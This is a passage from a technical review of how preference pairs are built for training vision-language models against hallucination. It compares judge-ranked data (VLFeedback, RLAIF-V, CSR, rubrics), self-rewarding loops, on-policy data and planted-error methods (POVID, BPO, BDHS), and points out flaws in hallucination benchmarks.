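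Li and colleagues labelled the answer with the higher average score as chosen and discarded ties. With averaging, a high helpfulness score can offset a low faithfulness score caused by a hallucination. Suppose GPT-4V gives "two cups" a 3 for helpfulness because it is terse, and 5 for the other two criteria. "Two cups and a spoon" might get 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics. Both average 4.33, so the pair is discarded. If the terse answer had received a 2 for helpfulness, the answer with the spoon would have been chosen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the scores. They also found that the helpfulness and faithfulness scores had very similar distributions, and suggest that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced how faithful GPT-4V judged it to be.

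GPT-4V agreed with human annotators slightly less often on the harmful prompts (71%) than on general ones, but still about as often as the humans agreed with each other (69%). Some disagreements arose because GPT-4V misread the image. GPT-4V also judged its own answers, giving them an average of 4.60 for visual faithfulness, compared with 3.58 for the best open models. It was probably the most accurate model in the pool, but these scores can't rule out a bias towards its own style.

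Li and colleagues used the pairs to tune Qwen-VL-Chat, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and called the result Silkie. Silkie scored higher than the original model on all six of their main benchmarks. The score on the perception part of MME rose from 1,439 to 1,540, and the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02 even though Silkie's answers were slightly longer. On MM-Vet, which tests combinations of visual and language skills, the score rose from 45.7 to 49.9.

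GPT-4V's ratings contained information that simple rules missed. Li and colleagues tested this by also building preference pairs with two such rules. When they always chose the longest answer, the MME perception score fell to 1,334. When they always chose GPT-4V's own answer, it fell to 1,210, largely because the model learned to write detailed answers where the test requires a specific format.

It is less clear whether training on the pairs worked better than plain imitation. Training Qwen-VL-Chat to copy GPT-4V's answers gave higher scores than Silkie's on MME perception (1,583) and MM-Vet (50.7), but it reduced performance on two visual reasoning tests. Zephyr's advantage over imitation was more consistent.

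Human corrections seem to reduce hallucination more per pair than VLFeedback's rankings do. Li and colleagues trained one model on the 1,400 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. The RLHF-V pairs improved the MMHal-Bench score but lowered the MME cognition and MM-Vet scores. The VLFeedback pairs improved MME perception and MM-Vet but barely changed MMHal-Bench. VLFeedback's broader improvement is roughly what one would expect, since its ranking criteria cover more than hallucination.

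The amount of data mattered too. Using less than a fifth of VLFeedback had almost no effect, while going from a fifth to the whole dataset raised the MM-Vet score from 45.1 to 49.9. VLFeedback has nearly five pairs per prompt, and many of them may be redundant if the Tülu 3 result on repeated prompts also holds for images. We can't tell from the scaling test, because it didn't vary the number of pairs per prompt separately from the size of the dataset. Amirloo and colleagues later retested VLFeedback in a more controlled comparison.

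### Recovering lost language ability

Preference data about images can also affect how a model handles text. In *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, Li, Lin and Pei (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B was worse at text-only conversation than Vicuna, the language model inside it, scoring 5.99 on MT-Bench against Vicuna's 6.57. They blame the image training data, which is mostly descriptive questions and has little of the writing, reasoning and coding found in text data.

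Li, Lin and Pei collected 5,084 prompts about scientific graphs and ordinary images, and sampled four answers to each from LLaVA itself, so the data was on-policy. Google's Gemini Pro rated the answers on five criteria. They avoided GPT-4 as the judge because it also grades several of the benchmarks. The answer with the highest total score became the chosen answer, and a rejected answer had to score at least two points lower.

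| Training of LLaVA-1.5-13B | MT-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.99 | 73.1 |
| Imitating Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 63.7 |
| Imitating its own best answers | 6.22 | 70.6 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 79.1 |

DPO therefore raised the model's MT-Bench score above Vicuna's, although every training prompt included an image. Li, Lin and Pei suggest that this kind of training mostly changes how a model presents information it has already learned, which would explain why so few examples were enough. Accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual knowledge, fell slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. LLaVA-RLHF had scored 60.1%.

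It's less clear how much of the gain came from Gemini's judgements. Li, Lin and Pei swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs and retrained. With a quarter swapped, the MT-Bench score fell to 6.35, which they take as evidence that the labels are reliable. But swapping half makes the labels random, and the model still scored 6.26, keeping more than a third of the improvement over LLaVA. This could be noise, since MT-Bench is small, or DPO on the model's own answers may help somewhat regardless of which answer is labelled as better.

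Another reason to doubt the judge is that Gemini's scores had a correlation below 0.1 with the human choices on 500 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. Li, Lin and Pei attribute this to the subjectivity of the human data, and say they often couldn't identify a clear winner themselves. That may be right, but the crowdworkers had instructions to look for hallucinations, and Gemini may have missed some.

### Rubrics for each question

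A fixed set of criteria is the same for a photo of two cups as for a chart of company profits. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) replaces it with a rubric, a checklist written for one image and one question. The method, rDPO, uses much newer models than VLFeedback did.

They have four models answer a large pool of questions and keep only those on which the models disagree. Several frontier models then each draft a checklist, and the drafts are merged with another prompt, keeping the items that most of them share. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and is either essential, meaning that a sound answer must satisfy it, or additional. If the dataset has trustworthy human answers, the models writing the checklist receive them and check that they would pass every essential item. If the human answers are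 unreliable, the models don't see them, so they can't copy the mistakes.

The model to be tuned then produces 32 answers per question. A judge gives each answer a credit $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item $k$, three times over, and the median counts. With $w_k$ as the weight of item $k$, the total is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s_k .$$

One example in the paper shows three aircraft and asks how many are visible. The number of planes is the essential item, with a weight of 3, and the three aircraft models are additional items with a weight of 1 each. "Three planes are visible" scores 3, and an answer that also names the models correctly scores 6. These two answers can't form a preference pair because a rejected answer must fail an essential item or get only partial credit on at least two. DPO therefore doesn't teach the model that a short correct answer is bad, whereas VLFeedback's averages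 could have that effect with "two cups".

Checklists can miss invented details. If the only essential item for the table photo is "states that there are two cups", then "two cups and a spoon" gets full credit even if there is no spoon. The response loses credit only if the checklist's writer included an item such as "names no other objects", and it is hard to anticipate everything a model might invent.

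On three public tests of diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning, rDPO raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-30B, the model being trained, from 81.1 to 82.7. Training on pairs selected only by whether the final answer was right lowered it to 75.8. Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 8.65 points on a broader in-house benchmark, but their baseline is the same model instructed to be concise, which had lowered its score from 59.5 to 52.4. Compared with the unmodified model, rDPO gained about 1.5 points. Without the rules about essential items, the score was 58.4, lower than before training, so much of the benefit depends on how the rubric selects pairs.

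Rubrics also made open judges somewhat more accurate, though frontier models had written the rubrics. The training experiments compare rubrics with answer checking, not with fixed criteria like those of VLFeedback, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from writing a new rubric for every question. DPO still receives only a chosen and a rejected answer, so the scores for individual rubric items aren't used in the training loss.

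## Judging without a stronger model: from Self-Rewarding Language Models to RLAIF-V

VLFeedback ranked answers with a stronger model, GPT-4V, which is possible only while a stronger model exists. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a text-only model judge its own answers instead. They also hoped the model would become a better judge as it trained, whereas a frozen reward model can't improve.

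### The loop for text

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set had 3,200 instructions with good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of 5, all consistent with the human rankings. After learning to imitate both sets, the model went through this loop twice:

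1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the average counts.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. Ties produce no pair.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the model for the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the loop to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, although the loop added no new scoring examples. Most of the improvement in judging came from the human rankings, since agreement was only 65.1%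 without the 1,630 scoring examples.

Longer answers may explain part of the higher win rate, because the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. The MT-Bench score also rose less in maths, coding and reasoning (from 3.83 to 4.17) than in the other categories (from 8.55 to 9.10). Yuan and colleagues suspect their prompts contained too little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at maths, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

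The judge may also share the writer's errors, which is a more basic problem. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that accurate rewards are hard to ensure when one model both writes and judges the responses. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Anyprefer* that a judge with the same weights as the writer can amplify the writer's biases.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the simplest version of self-rewarding, in which a model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it already gives that answer. Suppose a model gives "two cups and a spoon" a probability of 0.5 and "two cups" a probability of 0.3. The rewards are $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ and $\log 0.3 = -1.20$, so the answer with the spoon gets the higher reward, and training makes it even more likely. A judge that reads an answer and writes a score can do better, but only if it detects errors that it makes when writing answers.

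### Approving the invented spoon

There is less reason to expect that with images. A model that judges its own answer about a photo receives the same vectors from its image encoder as when it wrote the answer, so it can't recover a detail the encoder lost. If its language prior led it to mention a spoon that isn't in the photo, the same prior makes the spoon seem plausible when it judges. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, argue that an image-text model can therefore neglect the image both when it answers and when it judges.

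In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives a false description a higher probability than a true one. They had GPT-4 write three false versions of each of 1,000 detailed captions, one with an invented object, one with a wrong attribute and one with a wrong relation. LLaVA-1.5-7B preferred the false version in 61 cases for objects, 76 for attributes and 119 for relations. These rates, between 6% and 12%, probably understate how often a model would misjudge its own outputs, because GPT-4 wrote these errors, while a model judging itself would face errors it had given enough probability to generate.

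Self-judging can still help with images. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple version in which LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the better of two of its own answers. The share of captions with an invented object, measured with CHAIR, fell from 48.8% to 24.0%. Their comparison has no coverage score, so part of the drop may come from the model mentioning fewer objects. The model's LLaVA-Bench score also fell, from 63.4 to 61.2, and the 13-billion-parameter version's score fell by about five points.

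### Adding an image-text similarity score

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) adds a second opinion from CLIP, the image-caption model that LLaVA's encoder comes from. LLaVA writes several candidates for each sentence of an answer, and every candidate $s$ gets two scores. $R_T(s)$ is the probability that LLaVA gives to the sentence, the product of its token probabilities. $R_I(s)$ measures how well the sentence matches the image, as 100 times the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors, with negative values set to zero. The combined score is

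$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.9 .$$

The model extends the best and worst candidates with the next sentence. Once the answers are complete, the one with the highest total score becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. Zhou and colleagues used about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's training data and ran three rounds of DPO.

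CSR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 66.6 to 72.4. The average reached 68.5 with only the model's own probabilities and 67.5 with only the CLIP score. CSR lowered the CHAIR figure to 21.0%, only slightly below the 24.0% from plain self-judging. The difference was larger on LLaVA-Bench, where CSR scored 71.1 and plain self-judging scored 61.2.

It is unclear why the combination works so well. $R_T$ lies between 0 and 1, while $R_I$ can reach 100. As the formula stands, a one-point difference in similarity outweighs any difference in probability, so $R_T$ should only decide near-ties. Yet the 7B model scored almost five points lower without it. The formula also adds up the scores of all sentences, and neither score can be negative, so an extra sentence about a spoon that isn't in the image would raise an answer's total.

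CLIP-DPO drops the model's own score and ranks only by similarity. Ouali and colleagues had MobileVLM-v2, a family of small image-text models, write captions for images from its training data. They removed captions that matched the image poorly, as well as long captions, because CLIP learned mostly from short text. They then paired captions of similar length whose similarity scores differed by more than about 2 points, and kept the pair with the largest difference for each image. Adding 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from a language model brought the total to 750,000 pairs.

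On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 16.6%, while coverage fell a little, from 51.0 to 47.8. But the two smallest MobileVLM models hallucinated slightly more in their descriptions after training, although they got better at yes/no questions about images.

A similarity score is a rough check on a caption's details. In the cases where LLaVA had preferred GPT-4's false caption, CLIP scored the true one higher 83% of the time if the error was an invented object, but only 59% of the time for the type of error it handled worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

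The choice of CLIP model mattered too. Ouali and colleagues trained MobileVLM-v2 1.7B with four different scorers. Three raised its overall AMBER score from 81.4 to between 84 and 85.3, while the original CLIP ViT-L/14 lowered it to 79.8. They take this as a sign that the scorer has to be powerful. But SigLIP-L/16, a scorer of similar size, did well, and ViT-L/14 is closely related to MobileVLM's image encoder. A judge that shares the model's encoder may also miss the same errors. A shared encoder can't be the whole explanation, though, because CSR used a CLIP model that matched LLaVA's encoder and still helped.

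### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V keeps an image-text model as the judge and gives it an easier task. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, sample several answers to each prompt from the model in training, with the same settings and different random seeds. A language model splits every answer into single factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. An open image-text model then looks at the image and answers each question, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" are the result. If $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes", the answer's score is

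$$S = -n_{\text{rej}} .$$

The answer "two cups" contains one claim, which becomes the question "Are there two cups on the table?" Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. It rejects no claims, so $S = 0$. The answer "two cups and a spoon" contains a second claim, which becomes "Is there a spoon on the table?" If the judge gives "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.6, it rejects that claim, so $S = -1$ and "two cups" becomes the chosen answer.

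If the judge shares the writer's error and gives the spoon 0.6 for "yes", both answers score 0. The method then makes no pair, which wastes the example but doesn't teach the model to invent objects. A mistake about the two cups would also be harmless because it would lower both scores equally. The judge reverses the order only if it wrongly rejects a true claim that one answer makes and the other doesn't, such as a correct mention of a saucer.

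True claims don't raise the score, so an answer that mentions only the table would also get 0. Training on such scores could teach a model to say less. Yu and colleagues partly guard against this by dropping pairs with very short chosen answers until chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same average length.

RLAIF-V also tested asking the judge for one overall score per answer, as in the text loop, instead of splitting answers into claims. Human evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% when the judge checked single claims. Both figures are generous, because a pair counted as correct if the chosen answer was at least as good as the other. On Object HalBench, which looks for invented objects in detailed descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had errors in 54.5% of its answers before training. Training on pairs from overall scores reduced this to 53.1%, while training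 on pairs from single claims reduced it to 20.6%.

The judge in that test was LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters. A 12-billion-parameter judge that checked individual claims still lowered the figure to 33.0%, so the form of the question seems to matter more than the size of the judge. The same amount of VLFeedback data, ranked by GPT-4V, gave 37.9%.

The full method runs four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Yu and colleagues ran it once with the stronger LLaVA-NeXT judging LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, and once with OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, judging its own. The table shows the percentage of answers with a hallucination. People checked the 146 answers in the middle column.

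| Model | Object HalBench | Human check | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| After training, judged by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| After training, judged by itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 |

Self-judging worked for OmniLMM, and people found fewer hallucinations in its answers than in GPT-4V's. The gain on MMHal-Bench was much smaller, and GPT-4V remained ahead there. OmniLMM began with far fewer errors than LLaVA, so these results don't show that a weak model could train itself this way.

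The trained model can also help choose among new answers, by scoring them with the log-ratio that serves as the reward in DPO. Yu and colleagues divide this by the answer's length, because the raw value favours short answers. They sample many answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest reward. In the human check, using 16 samples further reduced the share of OmniLMM's answers with a hallucination, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

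### Tools for the judge

A judge can also get its facts from specialised vision models. In Anyprefer, Zhou and colleagues have the model in training write five answers, and give the judge the output of an object detector, a captioning model and a model that outlines objects. For the table photo, the detector might return boxes around a table and two cups but none around a spoon. The judge ranks the answers using this evidence, and the best and worst form a pair. Another model then rates the pair, and if the rating is too low, the system rewrites its prompts and tries again.

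Anyprefer's dataset has 58,000 pairs covering text, images, medical images and robot control. The method improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on nine image-text datasets by an average of 3.66%. Unlike self-rewarding, it doesn't use the same weights to generate and judge responses, but it avoids this by bringing back a stronger model. That model, GPT-4o, is the judge and also rates the pairs. We also can't tell from the average gain how much the tools contributed.

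### Whose answers the pairs contain

CSR, RLAIF-V and Anyprefer all train a model on its own answers. The case for such on-policy data follows from DPO's formula for the ideal model, which only rescales the reference model's probabilities. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the scaling factor is limited, an answer with a probability close to zero under the reference model also has a probability close to zero under the ideal model.

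Suppose the reference model gives "two cups" a probability of 0.1 and "two cups and a spoon" 0.5. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, its probability relative to the second grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which makes it about 4,400 times as likely as the second. Now suppose the chosen answer is instead a polished paragraph from GPT-4V, with a probability of $10^{-12}$. After the same increase, it is still more than 20 million times less likely than "two cups and a spoon".

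The mismatch also affects rejected answers. In a small test for CSR, with 500 samples, Zhou and colleagues found that LLaVA gave lower probabilities to rejected answers written by GPT-4 than to its own rejected answers.

The argument has limits. Training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, so off-policy pairs can help even if the model never produces the exact chosen answer. OPA-DPO, a 2025 method, relies on the same idea about on-policy data, and Yu and colleagues credit its developers with an earlier qualitative analysis.

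Yu and colleagues also found a weakness in ranking a model's own answers. If every answer contains an error, the best of them still becomes the chosen one. RLAIF-V would rank "two cups and a spoon" above "three cups and a spoon", and so reinforce the error about the spoon. To avoid this, they trained a classifier that takes the image, the question, a known correct answer and the model's answer, and estimates the probability of a hallucination. They pair a chosen answer that passes this check with a rejected one that fails, and discard prompts where all answers pass or all fail. This requires questions with known answers, which RLAIF-V doesn't need.

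After several rounds, each with new answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell by 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and 79.5% on Object HalBench. RLAIF-V had already achieved reductions of about 49% and 81% with the same starting model, so the stricter selection doesn't seem to have added much on these tests. The stricter method also gives more weight to pairs that the model is unsure about, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from on-policy data.

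Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, had GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5-7B each correct the same 200 LLaVA descriptions that contained hallucinations. LLaVA assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower probability than the originals, and its own corrections about the same probability. This confirms the mismatch but doesn't show that it harms training.

Their method, AVES-DPO, uses the self-corrected description as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Training on only 5,200 pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2%. However, coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5 to 40.8, so the model also described less. On MMHal-Bench, the share of the 13-billion-parameter version's answers with hallucinations rose from 54% to 58%. Lim and colleagues label the feedback "Self", but two object detectors and two much newer models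 from the Qwen3-VL family find the errors, and LLaVA only rewrites the text.

RLAIF-V provides the most direct evidence for on-policy data. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the prompts from RLHF-V, using three different sets of preference pairs. With pairs of the model's own answers, 10.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench mentioned objects that weren't in the image. When they replaced the chosen answers with the human-corrected ones from RLHF-V, the figure rose to 25.7%, even though those answers were more accurate. With the original RLHF-V pairs, which contain other models' errors, it was 28.5%.

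Other results suggest that the answers don't have to come from the model being trained. CLIP-DPO used captions from MobileVLM and more than halved LLaVA's hallucinations on AMBER. Yu and colleagues also trained four other models on pairs from OmniLMM, and some improved more than OmniLMM itself had. In both cases, the two answers in a pair came from the same model or closely related ones, so they probably differed less in style than a human correction and a model's answer do. That similarity may explain part of the benefit that researchers attribute to on-policy data. Amirloo and colleagues at Apple tested the value of generating new answers during training more directly, by running both online and offline DPO.

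## Planting errors in good answers: POVID and Apple's controlled comparison

A developer who plants an error in a good answer doesn't need a judge to decide which answer is better, and knows exactly where the two differ. VLFeedback and RLAIF-V instead sample several answers, which may not differ in accuracy.

Planting an error in a good answer also focuses the training on that error. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if two answers begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss. If the chosen answer is "There are two cups on the table" and the rejected one is "There are three cups on the table", the words "There are" have no effect on the loss. The words after the number don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text, but they are about equally likely in both answers, so the training mostly affects "two" and "three". In a VLFeedback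 pair, the answers often come from two different models, and every difference in wording, tone and length affects the loss along with the error.

### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

The good answer doesn't have to be very good, at least in text-only training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback every answer from a model at least about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Imitating the chosen answers, which came from weaker models, lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 64.5.

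Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They hypothesize that a pair with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ can improve a model even when $y_w$ is no better than what the model already writes.

A toy experiment measured quality by the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B originally used 5.9 headings on average, and 4.4 after it was trained to imitate answers with three headings. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

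The pairs show the model which way to change its answers, but not how far. If the planted visual errors always make the rejected answer mention one more object than the chosen one, a model may learn to mention fewer objects, even ones that are in the image.

Geng and colleagues also tried the idea at full scale. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They didn't need a judge to compare the answers, because the larger model's are usually better. They report that the result matches Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, while saving about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements and using about 6% as much computation to generate answers. The method worked only if the chosen answers weren't much worse than the starting model's own. Above that threshold, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected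 answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen answers.

They also prove that the difference between two teachers can improve a student even when learning from either teacher alone would make it worse. The proof covers only logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model.

### POVID and BPO

Image researchers were building pairs with planted errors more than a year earlier. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), Zhou, Cui and colleagues argue that ranking works poorly for images because both answers can be wrong. For their method, POVID, they take 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data, treat them as correct, and generate only the rejected answers.

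GPT-4V plants the errors. In captions, it adds objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, changes how objects relate to each other, or alters attributes such as colour. For example, in the rejected caption for a photo of two men in a small boat with a television, the men also have fishing poles, which is plausible but false. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V puts a mistake into the reasoning and changes the final answer only if the mistake requires it.

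Zhou and colleagues call the chosen answers ground truth, but GPT-4 wrote them without access to the images, so some of them probably contain errors too.

GPT-4V's errors are also not necessarily the ones that LLaVA makes. POVID therefore has LLaVA produce a further rejected answer from a noisy copy of the image. After $k$ steps of noise, the image is

$$x_{\text{img}}(k) = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\; x_{\text{img}} + \sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\; \epsilon ,$$

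where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. At $\bar{\xi}_k = 0.64$, for example, the image has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. With less visual information, LLaVA relies more on its language prior. In one picture with a knife and a plate, moderate noise made "fork" a more likely next word than "plate". With much more noise, the most likely word was "pixel".

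LLaVA produces the rejected answer by picking the most likely token at each position, given the noisy image and the preceding tokens of the *chosen* answer rather than its own output. Most of the rejected answer therefore repeats the chosen one. This happens during training, so the errors can change along with the model.

Let $d(y)$ be an answer's log-ratio from the DPO loss. POVID's loss then extends DPO to two rejected answers, one from GPT-4V and one from the noisy image:

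$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\, d(y_w) - \beta_1\, d(y_l^{\text{GPT-4V}}) - \beta_2\, d(y_l^{\text{noise}})\big)$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each answer counts, and $d(y_l^{\text{noise}})$ uses the noisy image. According to Amirloo and colleagues, the public code differs slightly in that it averages two ordinary DPO losses.

POVID reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 66.8% to 31.8%. Training with only the errors GPT-4V planted reduced it to 39.6%, and training with only the noisy images reduced it to 50.4%. Zhou and colleagues write that the noise helped on every benchmark, but on its own it lowered the POPE score from 85.90 to 85.19. Using both methods raised the score to 86.90.

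They also trained LLaVA on three older datasets with DPO. The share of captions with an invented object was 56.3% with VLFeedback, 54.0% with the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons and 44.6% with RLHF-V. POVID did better than all three, but the datasets differ in size, prompts and sources of answers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether planting errors was the reason.

*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method, BPO, a month after POVID. BPO uses about 168,000 examples, including detailed captions by GPT-4V and questions about images that contain text. It adds noise to the image encoder's output instead of to the pixels. In one example, the probability of the word "bear" falls as the noise increases, until words such as "person" and "man" become more likely.

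BPO uses Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, instead of GPT-4V to plant errors. Vicuna changes details of a correct answer without seeing the image, and is told to keep the result common in real life. This is cheap, and the errors should reflect the language prior that the training is meant to correct. Pi and colleagues report better scores on several benchmarks and fewer invented objects.

A weaker editor may make cruder errors. Even the instructions to Vicuna include a poor example, a caption in which a woman runs towards a car on a street with no cars. A model can reject that caption without using the image.

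### Hiding the image from the language model

Amirloo and colleagues found two faults in POVID's use of noise. The right amount seemed to differ between images, and choosing tokens one at a time often produced nonsense, such as "The jetliner in the image is blue. red." LLaVA would hardly ever write that sentence, so it learns little from a preference pair that includes it.

Their own method, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), leaves the picture unchanged and hides most of it from the language model. BDHS draws a random number $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of the vectors that represent the image:

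$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho_i \geq \rho_{\text{th}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The language model can attend only to vectors with $m_i = 1$. About 20 of every 2,000 vectors remain available at the preferred threshold of $\rho_{\text{th}} = 0.99$. Such a high threshold probably works because LLaVA 1.6 represents an image with many redundant vectors. When asked about a blue and red jetliner with most of the image hidden, the model calls it white. When noise is added to the pixels instead, the model tends to describe the image as blurry.

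To keep the rejected answer close to the chosen one, BDHS next cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point, keeps the beginning and has the model complete it. If the chosen answer is "There are two cups on the table. One of them is blue.", the model might receive "There are two cups" and continue with "and a spoon on the table". For the second sentence, it receives the original first sentence and "One of them", and might continue with "is white". Because the context contains the original first sentence and not the one with the spoon, errors don't carry over into later sentences. If a sentence starts with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps the word half the time, since the rest of the sentence would otherwise often give the answer away.

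Some completions only rephrase the original. BDHS therefore compares the two answers with a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. If the cosine similarity is above 0.97, it generates another completion, up to five attempts in all. On the fifth attempt, the model writes a whole answer without guidance. More than 74% of the answers differed enough after one attempt, and over 90% after four. Even with the image completely hidden, about 7% of the unguided answers closely matched the original. The model had either guessed them or memorised them, as the questions came from its training data.

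Amirloo and colleagues say that BDHS needs no external model. The model being trained does produce the errors, but the similarity check uses a ready-made model, and the chosen answers are those GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA's instruction data.

### Faults in the tests

Amirloo and colleagues checked the tests as well as the datasets, and found problems with most of the hallucination scores in this field. Most of their models stayed between 86 and 88 on POPE, even when other scores improved. The team read 100 of the answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the answer key was incorrect or debatable in as many as 20 cases. Whether a picture contains a "car", for example, can depend on whether a truck counts as one. If a model scores 88% and a fifth of its errors are errors in the key, its true accuracy is just over 90%, unless the key also has mistakes in the model's favour.

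On MMHal-Bench, they disagreed with GPT-4's score in 21 of 96 cases. RLHF-V's human evaluation had already cast doubt on this test. GPT-4 both flagged correct answers and missed hallucinations. One model correctly answered that a picture showed four people (a man, a woman and two children), but GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination, apparently because the reference answer said only that there were four people. In another case, GPT-4 missed an invented side view of a backpack.

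The Apple researchers therefore made a version in which GPT-4o receives the image along with the reference text, and found that it matched human judgements of hallucination better. A training method can appear to help under one version but not under the other. The scores below come from the version with the image.

CHAIR and Object HalBench also missed obvious hallucinations. This matters because POVID made its largest gain on CHAIR, and RLAIF-V did especially well on Object HalBench. Amirloo and colleagues instead report recall, the percentage of the objects known to be in an image that a model mentions in its description. Recall serves the same purpose as AMBER's coverage score.

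### One model, several datasets

To compare the datasets, Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on each one, once in full and once on 5,000 random examples. The model is stronger than LLaVA 1.5 but is now old. The last two rows use BDHS to make new rejected answers for the 5,000 POVID examples. "Online" means the model creates these answers during training.

| Preference data | POPE | MMHal, with image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
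|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.68 |
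| BDHS, 5,000 | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
| BDHS online, 5,000 | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 | 74.09 |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. The untrained model scores 80.85 on LLaVA-Bench here and 78.96 in another of the study's tables. The researchers also searched over training settings and reported the best result for each method.

Training on VLFeedback raised the LLaVA-Bench score by almost 10 points, enough to pass the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, which scored 88.35, but it lowered the POPE score by more than 4 points. With only 5,000 of its examples, both effects nearly disappeared. How much of VLFeedback a developer would want to use therefore depends on how they weigh helpfulness against performance on POPE.

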